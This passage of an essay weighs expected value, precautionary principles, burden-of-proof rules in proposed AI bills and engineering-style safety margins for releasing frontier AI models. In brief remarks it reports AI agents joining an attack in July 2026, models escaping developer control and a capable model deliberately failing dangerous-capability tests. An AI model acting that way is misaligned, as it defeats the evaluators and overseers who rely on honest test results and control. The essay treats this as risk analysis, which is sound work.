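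All this assumes that the information will arrive while the developer waits. Some of it may come only from deployment. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers often give a model less computing power, fewer attempts and worse tools than its later users will have, and that most tests study one model in isolation. Another year of such tests might reveal little about what happens when millions of people and other AI systems use the model. Suppose the year of waiting reveals a real danger with probability q and never raises a false alarm. Waiting is then worth

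50(1 − p) − 500p(1 − q)

At p = 5%, this beats publishing now only if the tests would catch more than 90% of dangers, but at p = 8%, they need to catch only 15%. The objection is therefore strongest when the developer already has good reason to think the risk is low.

A developer that needs to learn from use can also begin with a restricted release, which it can still withdraw. If it offers the model to selected customers for a year, at half the total values in the original table, and then releases it fully only if it proves safe, the expected value is 80 − 105p. At p = 5% this is about 75, more than any plan in the table above. The restricted release also does well if the developer knows only that p is between 1% and 30%, because its expected value is then between 48.5 and 79 and never more than about 15 below that of the best plan in that table.

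These figures overstate the value of the restricted release because they rest on the assumption that selected customers would reveal every danger. A hospital or a bank will not use a model as a criminal would. If a year with such customers revealed only half of the real dangers, the restricted release would be worth about 62 at p = 5%, less than hosting the model for everyone. The developer also learns nothing from a wider release unless someone records what people do with the model and what harm follows.

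## Precautionary principles

A developer that waits for proof of harm may get it too late. Regulators long disregarded warnings about asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time scientists established the link, much of the damage could no longer be prevented. A precautionary principle calls for protective action against a serious threat before scientists have established the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses the plural because people want such principles for different purposes, some to choose between actions and others to decide what evidence to accept or how to organise the decision.

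### Threat, evidence and response

The economist Alan Randall describes the structure that precautionary principles share. If the evidence that an activity poses a threat is stronger than some level E, and the threat is more serious than some level T, people should respond with a remedy more potent than some level R. Different choices of E, T and R produce very different principles.

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference on the environment adopted in 1992. Under it, states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in the United States, and agreed on a stronger statement. It says that people should take precautions, that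 whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof, and that the decision process should be open and democratic, include the people who might be affected, and consider every alternative, including doing nothing.

The table compares these two with later proposals by the philosophers David Resnik and Martin Peterson, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports them.

| Version | Threat | Evidence required | Response |
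|---|---|---|---|
| Rio (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread (1998) | Harm to health or the environment | Some causal links still unproven | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| Resnik (2003) | A serious threat | Scientific arguments that make it plausible | Take reasonable measures |
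| Peterson (2003) | Any outcome worse than a fixed level | Any probability above zero | Remove the option from the list |

Suppose the developer in the worked example knows only that p, the chance that its tests missed a danger, is between 1% and 30%. Under the Rio version, it could release the model fully, provided it did not put off worthwhile safeguards just because nobody had proved the danger. Under the Wingspread version, it would first have to show that the model was safe enough. Under Peterson's rule, with the fixed level at −500, it could not release the model fully even if p were one in a billion.

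The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers weak versions like Rio's trivial, because everyone already agrees that action need not wait for absolute proof. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagrees because he thinks the weak version restricts which decision methods people may use, since a method that needs precise probabilities will lead to inaction whenever they are missing. He therefore rejects cost-benefit analysis in such cases. The asbestos case also suggests that people did not always follow this supposedly trivial principle. But the weak version requires little of a developer that has considered a safeguard and judged it too expensive.

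### Gardiner's restricted maximin

Maximin, which compares only worst outcomes, looks like a natural way to make precaution precise, but it can sacrifice enormous benefits. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using it only under certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls's theory of justice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four:

1. The decision-makers cannot know the probabilities, or have only very unreliable estimates of them.
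2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats they consider are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is a family that insures its house, paying a premium it will hardly miss to avoid ruin. He thinks the dispute over climate change is mostly about whether his principle's conditions hold, and in particular which outcomes are unacceptable. People who disagree about AI could also accept his principle and still disagree about what developers should do.

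AI development often meets the first condition for using maximin, that reliable probabilities are unavailable. Informed forecasters disagree enormously about the chance of a catastrophe, and none of their estimates is about the release of a particular model. A small update to a familiar product does not meet the condition, because the product has a long record. In an intermediate case, a developer might be able to narrow the probability of catastrophe to between 1% and 30%, which is useful information that maximin would ignore.

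The second condition, that decision-makers care little about the gains they would give up, is the hardest to meet. If Bostrom is right, advanced AI could prevent many deaths. Economic gains are easier to give up, at least for people who are already rich, but few people would be indifferent to them. Even the most cautious of Jones's planners would accept a substantial risk of extinction in exchange for growth and longer lives, so they care about the gains more than the condition allows.

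The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition differently. He suggests that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can compensate for them, so the gains need not be small for the condition to hold. Human extinction is a good candidate for such an outcome. But people accept slight risks of death for trivial benefits whenever they cross a road to buy a newspaper. Defenders of Aldred's reading may reply that the end of humanity is different from one person's death. They would then have to explain why humanity should refuse even a tiny risk of extinction in exchange for a cure for every disease.

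A better defence starts with what the developer would give up. A company that holds back its newest model still sells the earlier ones, so its customers lose only the improvement, and only during the delay. This makes the second condition much more plausible for a delay of a few months than for a permanent halt to AI development. But even a short delay matters a great deal to some people. A patient with an incurable disease has more reason to care about the medical gains than a healthy executive does, and Gardiner's condition depends on what the decision-makers care about.

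The worked example shows how the third condition narrows the principle. Suppose that a loss of 1,000 is intolerable but a loss of 50 is merely bad. The condition then counts against full release, but not against restricted release. Under ordinary maximin, the developer would still choose holding, because 0 is better than −50. Gardiner's principle doesn't support choosing holding over restricted release, so the developer would need another method to decide between them. If the developer compares only full and restricted release, the second condition is also easier to satisfy, because restricted release already provides 60 of the 100 in benefits.

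The guaranteed minimum must be acceptable, and it must really be guaranteed. Holding back a model secures very little if a competitor releases a similar one a month later. As for the fourth condition, the attack that OpenAI's agents joined in July 2026 makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as unrealistic. But the attack was far from a catastrophe, and people can still reasonably dispute whether such incidents could grow into one.

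### Sunstein's objection and Steel's reply

Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. The version he criticizes requires regulating anything that might endanger health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. But regulation may create risks too. If releasing a model might help criminals and withholding it might deprive hospitals of a treatment, the principle forbids the developer from doing either.

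Defenders reply that Sunstein criticizes an unusual version of the precautionary principle, since most versions apply only to severe threats. Randall points out that Sunstein's argument also assumes that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites historical case studies in which they were not. Those cases come from research on ignored warnings, so they probably overstate how often inaction is the greater danger.

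Steel's reply does not depend on history. He requires a precautionary principle to specify a harm, a level of knowledge and a precaution, and to keep the three in proportion. Proportionality has two parts:

- Consistency means that the principle must not also recommend against the precaution it recommends.
- Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

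To apply a precautionary principle, the developer first chooses a safety target, then the least demanding evidence requirement that still gives consistent advice. Suppose the target is to avoid any loss worse than 500, and the developer takes seriously any threat with a plausible scientific account. Restricted release and holding both meet the target, but full release does not. Restricted release is the more efficient of the two, because it gives up 40 in benefits if the tests are right, whereas holding gives up 100.

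Suppose someone plausibly argues that hospitals will need unrestricted access to the model to stop an epidemic, and that without it the loss would be 600. All three options then fail, and the developer has to raise the standard of evidence until at least one passes. If the evidence for the epidemic is weaker than the evidence that the model is dangerous, restricted release and holding become acceptable again. If the evidence is equally strong on both sides, raising the standard excludes both threats at once, and the principle no longer guides the choice. Steel's method therefore avoids contradiction, but it cannot settle a dispute when the catastrophes on both sides are equally credible. Efficiency also brings back some weighing, because the developer has to estimate the losses each precaution would cause.

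Sometimes people cannot agree which option is the cautious one. Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that iron acetate might save. Some scientists think the treatment would work, some think the lake will recover anyway, and others think it will die whatever people do. Hansson assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm the treatment would do to land animals that drink the water.

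| Option | If the treatment works | If the lake recovers anyway | If the lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for the treatment. The treatment is better under minimax regret, since its largest regret is 5 rather than 7. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he would leave the lake alone. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke defend minimax regret as the better form of precaution because it gives some weight to missed benefits. A developer could face the same disagreement when deciding whether to release a model that might repair dangerous software flaws or might help criminals exploit them.

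### How much evidence is enough

Critics also often object that anyone who can imagine a catastrophe can invoke the principle. This is a fair criticism of Peterson's rule, which removes an option if there is any chance of a sufficiently bad outcome. Someone could claim that holding a model back has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to nuclear war, and the developer would have to remove that option too.

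*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The paper acknowledges that scientists disagree on the probability of extinction, but says most accept that it is above zero. On its own, a probability above zero would be a very weak test, since many far-fetched disasters also meet it. The paper also cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. These opinions are better evidence, though the poor record of AI forecasts is a reason to treat them carefully.

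Most defenders of precaution require a minimum of evidence for a threat. Resnik asks for scientific arguments that the threat is plausible, for example that it fits with what scientists already know or that something similar has happened before. He allows that a plausible threat may be almost certain not to happen. By this test, a developer could take loss of control over AI seriously, because researchers can describe how it might come about and have seen smaller failures of the same kind. The developer could ignore a claim that holding back a model would start a nuclear war until someone explained how that would happen.

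Some defenders of a single threshold hold that once a very severe harm is plausible, its probability hardly matters. The problem is that a threat just short of the threshold is then ignored, while one just past it may determine the decision, even though the evidence for the two is almost the same. Randall proposes a more gradual approach, which requires less evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce further evidence about the threat. A developer would need only a modest reason to run another month of tests or monitor a restricted release, because it would learn something from either, but a much better reason to abandon the model permanently.

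The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Critics object that people who did this consistently would end up with a distorted picture of the world. The philosopher Stephen John answers that researchers try to avoid false discoveries, whereas regulators should worry more about declaring a dangerous substance safe.

A developer can follow John's advice by setting its tests to raise the alarm early, while still reporting its honest estimate of p. In the worked example, suppose it chooses restricted release after an alarm and full release otherwise. A false alarm then lowers the payoff by 40, the difference between full and restricted release of a safe model. A missed danger lowers it by 950, the difference between restricted release (−50) and full release (−1,000) of a dangerous one. The developer should therefore accept up to about 24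 false alarms to avoid one missed danger. But this is an ordinary expected-value calculation, which helps explain why some critics consider precautionary principles redundant.

### Peterson's impossibility results

Peterson (2006) argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a decision rule. He proved that two versions of it conflict with conditions that most people would accept. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) proves both results from fewer and weaker assumptions.

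The first result uses a principle that makes an option unacceptable if it is more likely than another to cause a catastrophe. If the two are equally likely to cause one, both are acceptable. This principle conflicts with a condition called covariance, which says that an option improves when probability shifts from a bad outcome to a better one and nothing else changes. The following options, with invented numbers, show the conflict.

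| Option | One million deaths | One billion deaths | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Y | 1% | 9% | 90% |

Each option has a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the principle permits both. Covariance permits only X, because a catastrophe under X would kill a million people rather than a billion. This is only a limited objection to precaution. As Stewart notes, a defender may want to use other considerations when two catastrophes are equally likely, and could drop the principle's second clause.

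The second result uses a weaker principle that is harder to give up. Under this principle, an option is unacceptable if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause an equally bad catastrophe, and neither chance is negligible. The principle conflicts with an Archimedean condition, which allows some trade-offs. In Peterson's version of the condition, a better chance of a good outcome can make up for some increase in the chance of a catastrophe. Stewart's version is much weaker and requires only one pair of options, with the same possible outcomes, in which the option that is sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe is still acceptable.

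| Option | Catastrophe | Cure for most cancers | Ordinary product |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Y | 2% | 90% | 8% |

If one percentage point counts as a sufficient difference, the principle rules out Y. Anyone who thinks that a 90% chance of the cure could make Y acceptable has to reject the principle.

Defenders had hoped to avoid Peterson's results by pointing to the cases they meant the principle to cover. The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that Peterson assumes all outcomes can be compared in value, although there may be no common scale for a catastrophe and a new medicine. Steel objected that nobody can say exactly how much extra benefit would offset a given increase in danger.

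Stewart avoids both objections by asking only which options are acceptable. Two options can both be acceptable without one being better or the two being equally good, so the proof does not need a common scale or an exact offset. Stewart also allows for deep uncertainty by leaving some events unranked in likelihood, as happens when the probabilities in a set rank them differently.

The second theorem is easy to prove, because the principle rejects every option of a certain kind and the condition says that at least one of them is acceptable. The theorem is useful because it shows what an advocate of precaution has to accept. She can reject Y however good the cure would be, which is consistent but hard to defend. She can also restrict the principle, as Gardiner does. His version applies only when people care little about further gains, so it does not apply to someone who would choose Y for the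 sake of the cure, since that person cares about them a great deal. Restricting the principle to cases in which nobody can tell which option is more dangerous would be much stranger, because a developer would lose its reason for precaution as soon as it found out which one was.

A decision-maker can also use weighing and precaution in sequence. Stewart describes a rule that keeps only the options that are best on at least one member of the set of probabilities, then chooses among them by maxmin expected utility. The philosopher Paul Bartha and colleagues reverse the order, so the decision-maker first avoids catastrophe and then maximises expected value.

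The two rules can select different options. If p is between 1% and 3%, full release has the highest expected value throughout that range, so the first rule selects it. If only the loss of 1,000 counts as a catastrophe, Bartha's rule excludes full release and selects restricted release. If p is between 1% and 30%, both rules select restricted release. The choice of rule therefore matters most when the developer thinks the danger is small but cannot exclude it. Someone who finds it absurd to give up large benefits over a one-in-a-million risk will prefer the first rule, unless Bartha's includes a threshold for negligible risks.

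### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. In the worked example, full release is the best option only if p is below about 4%. Suppose the evidence shows only that p is between 1% and 30%. If the developer has to show that p is below 4%, it fails and cannot release the model fully. If the government instead has to show that p is above 4%, it fails too, and the developer may release the model fully.

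The Wingspread statement is usually interpreted to mean that a developer must show its product is safe to some agreed standard. Critics sometimes take it to require proof of complete safety, which would stop almost any new technology. Requiring developers to show safety also gives them a reason to investigate. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri points out that when a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker may prefer not to look for problems. In her view, the two sides could share the burden of proof. People who want restrictions would provide some evidence of a serious or irreversible threat, and the developer would have to supply information about its product before receiving approval.

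In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a standard that developers could try to meet, which requires a written argument for the system's safety that is logically sound and based on evidence. Any simplifications must be accurate enough for the decision, and the argument must explain where it departs from outside sources. The decision-maker should be able to explain the argument, make predictions from it and state what she does not understand. They applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, but have not yet tried their tests of understanding on decision-makers.

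Barrett and colleagues require as much understanding for a decision not to deploy a model as for a decision to deploy it. This is hard to reconcile with the Wingspread approach, under which a lack of understanding is reason enough to keep a model off the market. A company or regulator that adopted the equal requirement would still need a rule for what to do until someone has that understanding.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. In an introductory clause, signatories recognise the important role of the precautionary principle when scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment of a risk. The clause's only specific consequence is that developers should consider current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. Another clause calls for assessments in proportion to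 the risks.

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory has to identify and analyse the severe risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It also reports these steps to the EU's AI Office. The developer therefore has to make the case for safety and is also the first to judge whether that case is good enough.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Several stronger proposals are before Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and that independent organisations would check the models. They consider this in effect a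 formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress could not wait while companies regulated themselves, as it had with social media.

Requiring approval before release puts the burden on the developer, but how heavy that burden is depends on the standard for approval. If the regulator approved every model in which it found no danger, a developer could still benefit from ignorance. Under the SAFE AI Act, another of the proposals, models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators would test them inside the companies. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

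A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would put the burden of justifying a block on the government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only a federal court could order the block, and the Commerce Department would have to argue for it.

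Deep uncertainty would make such a case very difficult to win. If officials knew only that the probability of disaster was between 1% and 30%, they could hardly show that a disaster was imminent. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. One reasonable argument for making the government prove its case is that officials could otherwise block a model for political reasons. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the executive branch targeted it. But a court could guard against such abuse without requiring proof that a catastrophe is imminent.

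Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described the company's draft bill as a translation of its ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that people who circulate a bill are understood to want what is in it. In October the company promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. On 1 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, again asked Congress to regulate frontier AI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic.

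Neither the MONITOR Act nor the SAFE AI Act had become law by 4 December 2026, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

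## Safety margins

A developer that accepts a precautionary principle still has to decide how far short of the danger to stop. Engineers make the same decision whenever they build something that could collapse. They cannot know exactly how much weight a bridge will carry or how strong its steel will turn out to be, so they make the bridge stronger than their calculations require. A safety margin is a deliberate gap between the level of danger that people judge tolerable and the level at which they stop or add protection. Its purpose is to absorb error. (It has nothing to do with marginal risk, which is the risk one developer adds to what others would cause anyway.)

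### Safety factors in engineering

Engineers usually express the gap as a safety factor, which is the load a structure can bear divided by the largest load they expect:

safety factor = capacity / expected load

A bridge that can bear 200 tonnes and should never carry more than 100 has a safety factor of 2. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) traces the term to an engineering manual of 1858. In some fields people add a fixed amount instead of multiplying. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft a minimum distance apart.

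According to Hansson, standard accounts of structural mechanics give five reasons for a safety factor. The load may be heavier than the engineer foresaw, the material may be weaker, the theory of how the structure fails may be imperfect, the structure may fail in a way nobody knows about, or somebody may make a mistake. The table applies invented errors to the bridge, one after another.

| What goes wrong | Load (tonnes) | Strength (tonnes) |
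|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 200 |
| Traffic is 20% heavier than planned | 120 | 200 |
| The steel is also 15% weaker than expected | 120 | 170 |
| The true strength is another 20% lower, because the engineer's formula was wrong | 120 | 136 |
| An unknown kind of corrosion removes a further 15% | 120 | 116 |

The bridge survives three errors at once but collapses after a fourth. The engineer had to leave enough margin for the combined effect of the first three, but did not have to predict any of them.

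Toxicologists use a similar method because they cannot ethically give people larger and larger doses until someone falls ill. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes how toxicologists start from the highest dose that did no observable harm to animals. They commonly divide it by 10 because humans may be more sensitive than the animals, and by 10 again because some humans are more sensitive than others. If the highest such dose for rats is 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, they would accept 0.04 milligrams per kilogram for people.

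### Why engineers keep safety factors

Engineers can also estimate the probability that a structure will fail, a method they call probabilistic risk analysis. In principle this is more exact, because an engineer could look for the cheapest bridge with less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapse.

Hansson gives several reasons why the method cannot replace safety factors. Engineers rarely have enough data on extreme cases. Two curves may fit the measured strengths of steel samples equally well but give very different probabilities for the rare piece weak enough to bring a bridge down. People also respond to safer designs in ways that nobody can reliably quantify. For instance, drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later. Finally, the calculation may contain a mistake, and it is hard to see how it could correct for that possibility.

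Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to the risk analysis, the chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they would be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the outcome may be disastrous if the analysis is wrong.

A defender of expected value can reply that the calculation should include the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose the analysis gives a one-in-a-billion chance of sinking, but one such analysis in a thousand is badly wrong, and a ship with a bad analysis has a 1% chance of sinking. The overall chance is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as high, and the cost per life saved falls from $1 billion to about $100,000. This is a good reply when someone knows how often such analyses are badly wrong, but nobody knows that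 for a new kind of ship.

*Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that engineers need both. Probabilistic analysis helps them decide which dangers to deal with first and assess how much a protective measure achieves, but safety factors remain indispensable for dangers whose probability cannot be meaningfully estimated. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) lists 24 principles that safety engineers use and argues that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps to explain them. It sorts the principles into four groups: designs that avoid the danger altogether, reserves of strength, designs that fail safely, and procedures.

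Some critics think engineers rely too much on safety factors. *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* argues that human error causes most structural failures and that safety factors do not cover it, although it is on the standard list of things they are meant to cover. They may cover some human errors but not others. A factor of 2 would save a bridge whose designer overestimated its strength by 30%, but not one whose builders left out a main support.

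Clausen and Cantwell regard safety-factor rules as decision procedures, not criteria of rightness. They compare these rules to the rule of staying at least three seconds behind the car in front. The three-second rule reflects reaction times, brakes and how much people care about arriving quickly, but a driver can follow it without thinking about any of these.

### Stopping short of a dangerous ability

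Most developers state their limits as capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed. A developer that uses a margin adds those safeguards, or stops, while its model still seems to be some way below the threshold. It does this mainly because its tests may understate what the model can do, the model may improve after the tests when people give it better tools or further training, and the safeguards may fail.

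In the worked example, full release is the best option only if p, the chance that the tests missed a danger, is below about 4%. If the developer's past estimates of such chances have been too low by up to a factor of three, it would need an estimate below about 1.3% to be confident that p is below 4%. If they have been too low by a factor of ten, it would need an estimate below 0.4%. Few developers could support such a low figure with evidence, so a margin that large would effectively ban full release.

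The margin changes the decision when the estimate is between 1.3% and 4%. At an estimate of 2%, a developer that compares expected values without a margin chooses full release, while one that uses the margin chooses restricted release. The table gives the value of each option when the estimate is three times too high, correct, and three times too low.

| True p | Full release | Restricted release | Gain or loss from using the margin |
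|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67% | 92.7 | 59.3 | −33.4 |
| 2% | 78 | 57.8 | −20.2 |
| 6% | 34 | 53.4 | +19.4 |

The case for a margin depends on errors being mostly underestimates. If the estimate is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, the margin loses 7 on average. If two errors in three are underestimates, it gains about 2. Developers have some reason to expect mostly underestimates, since undiscovered abilities, later improvements and failed safeguards all make a model more dangerous than it appeared in testing. But a developer that had already allowed for these in its estimate would count them twice by adding a margin.

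### Margins in the EU code and in early policies

The European Commission's code is more specific about margins than about precaution. Under its Measure 4.1, a developer defines tiers for each severe risk, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. When the developer judges whether a risk is acceptable, it has to include a safety margin that is appropriate for the risk and allows for three kinds of uncertainty:

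- The source of the risk may change, for example if the model's abilities improve after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, because testers did not bring out the model's full ability or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past.
- The safeguards may not work, because someone gets round them, switches them off or subverts them.

If the developer can reasonably foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable, it must deal with that before proceeding. Its report to the EU's AI Office must detail the margins and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold.

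The code does not specify how large a margin should be. A developer that allows for 10% errors and one that allows for tenfold errors could both call their margins appropriate. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. But they have to decide in advance, which makes it harder to relax the standard just before a release. Regulators will presume that a company that follows the code complies with the AI Act, so companies have a strong incentive to sign.

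In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic set a numerical safety margin. It measured progress in effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic aimed to design its tests to trigger a warning at a level of ability that a model could reach with one sixth of the effective compute needed for the dangerous level. It would test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

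Suppose the dangerous level is 600 units of effective compute, so the alarm should sound at 100. A model trained with 99 units would not set it off, and the next test would come at 396 units. The dangerous level would still be about 1.5 times that amount. So even in this unlucky case, the policy left some room for tests that raised the alarm late, though much less than the factor of six suggests.

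Other companies had versions of the same idea. Google DeepMind's policy of February 2025 included an "alert threshold", meant to warn the company that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. OpenAI's policy of December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. By March 2025, Anthropic was asking its staff for a written case that the threshold was "sufficiently far away". A written case can use more evidence than a fixed multiple of compute, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company has followed its policy.

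### Anthropic's precaution of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called ASL-3, than it had used for earlier models. These protections made it harder to steal the model's weights and to get the model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that the model was capable enough to need them, although it had not established this.

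*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. A critic could conclude that Anthropic had protected the public from a danger that did not exist.

The trial's support for that conclusion depends on how large an effect it could have detected. Suppose that half of the 153 people receive AI help and that 5% of novices would complete the tasks without it. If AI help doubled that rate to 10%, the trial would find a statistically significant difference at most about one time in five. If it raised the rate to 25%, the trial would find the difference about nine times in ten. On these assumptions, the null result is good evidence against a very large effect but weak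 evidence against a doubling. The result also covers only novices. People with some laboratory training might gain more from AI, because they would know which questions to ask, or less, because they would need less help.

Anthropic had to decide without the trial, so the trial's results do not settle whether the precaution was worthwhile. A precaution can be the right choice even if the model later turns out to be safe. Anthropic's decision was reasonable if, on the evidence of May 2025, the chance of danger was high enough to justify the protections' downsides, including blocking some researchers' harmless questions. The trial cannot show what that chance was, and it did not measure the downsides.

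A developer should still learn from such a result. If larger trials also found little effect, Anthropic would have a good reason to use a smaller margin for models of similar ability. It would have less reason to do so for much stronger models, because a trial of mid-2025 systems does not measure how much help later systems give.

### What a margin requires

To choose a safety factor, an engineer needs a quantity to measure, the value at which the structure fails, and some idea of how large the errors may be. AI developers have trouble determining each of these.

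AI developers can measure a model's test scores, but they don't know how much danger a given score represents. Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of virology questions correctly, and its developer would worry about a model that answered 80%. The safety factor is nominally 2, but nobody knows whether the second model would be twice as dangerous as the first, a hundred times as dangerous or no more dangerous. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls capabilities an indirect proxy for risk. In aviation, regulators can limit risk directly because they have data and understand how aircraft fail. US guidance, for example, allows a failure that would prevent continued safe flight at most once in a billion flight-hours. The forum acknowledges that frontier AI has little historical data and may fail in ways nobody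 has seen before.

Collman and colleagues argue that developers of frontier AI face a more basic problem, because they do not know the limits of the harm they could cause. Engineers can estimate how bad a bridge collapse could be, and even a disastrous one will not kill a billion people. AI developers can list the dangers they think of and watch for warning signs of each, but the list will be incomplete. Because abilities tend to improve together, a model that crosses one threshold on the list may also have crossed others that nobody wrote down. Several different abilities may also make the same harm possible, so there may be no single level at which a model becomes dangerous.

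Safety margins on tests of a model's capabilities protect against errors about known dangers much better than against dangers missing from the developer's list. Extra steel can help a bridge survive some failures that its designer never listed, but a margin on a biology test does nothing about a model's skill at persuasion, which Anthropic's March 2025 policy left out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand it well enough.

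Tests can also underestimate a model's dangerous abilities. A bridge that holds a 100-tonne load may be able to hold more, so any error is on the safe side. But a model that fails a dangerous task may still be able to do it with a better prompt or further training, and a capable model might even fail on purpose. Collman and colleagues therefore say that tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, and that developers make a dangerous mistake when they treat it as an upper bound. They add that OpenAI's plan to test after each doubling of effective compute assumed that no smaller increase could unlock a dangerous ability, but nobody knew whether that was true.

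Defenders of margins can accept most of this and still want a margin. Collman and colleagues themselves say that a developer that cannot detect the dangers its tests miss should make very conservative decisions. Their argument counts much more against a developer that cites its margin as proof of safety than against one that uses a margin because it has nothing better.

### How large a margin should be

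Even with good data, someone has to decide how much error to allow for. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes this as a trade-off between false negatives, in which a developer accepts a risk that is too high, and false positives, in which it gives up benefits or pays for protection unnecessarily. The paper suggests a larger margin for harms that are more serious or harder to reverse.

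Dutch nuclear regulation includes a rule of this kind. It limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people to

1/100,000 × 1/N²

The Dutch rule allows an accident that kills 10 people a probability of at most one in 100,000 a year, and one that kills 100 people at most one in 10 million. An accident ten times as deadly must therefore be a hundred times less likely, whereas a rule based on expected deaths would require it to be only ten times less likely. Measurements of reactors could not show whether this is the right amount of extra caution, because that depends on how much worse people think one large accident is than many small ones.

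A conventional margin can also be too small. In an invented example from Clausen and Cantwell, toxicologists find that a substance does not blind rats at 4 milligrams per kilogram. They divide by 10 to allow for the difference between species, which gives a supposedly safe human dose of 0.4. But the evidence shows only that the highest harmless dose for rats is between 2 and 7.3, and that humans may be anywhere from 0.22 to 13 times as sensitive. The highest harmless dose for humans could therefore be anywhere from about 0.15 to 33, so the data do not show that 0.4 is safe. A developer that copied another company's factor of three without checking the size of its own errors could make the same mistake.

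A company that wants to release its model can also cancel out the safety margin by arguing for a lower risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that strict risk limits give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and recommend that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, they would use risk limits mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and would not base a decision solely on either one.

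### Learning from errors, adding barriers and inviting review

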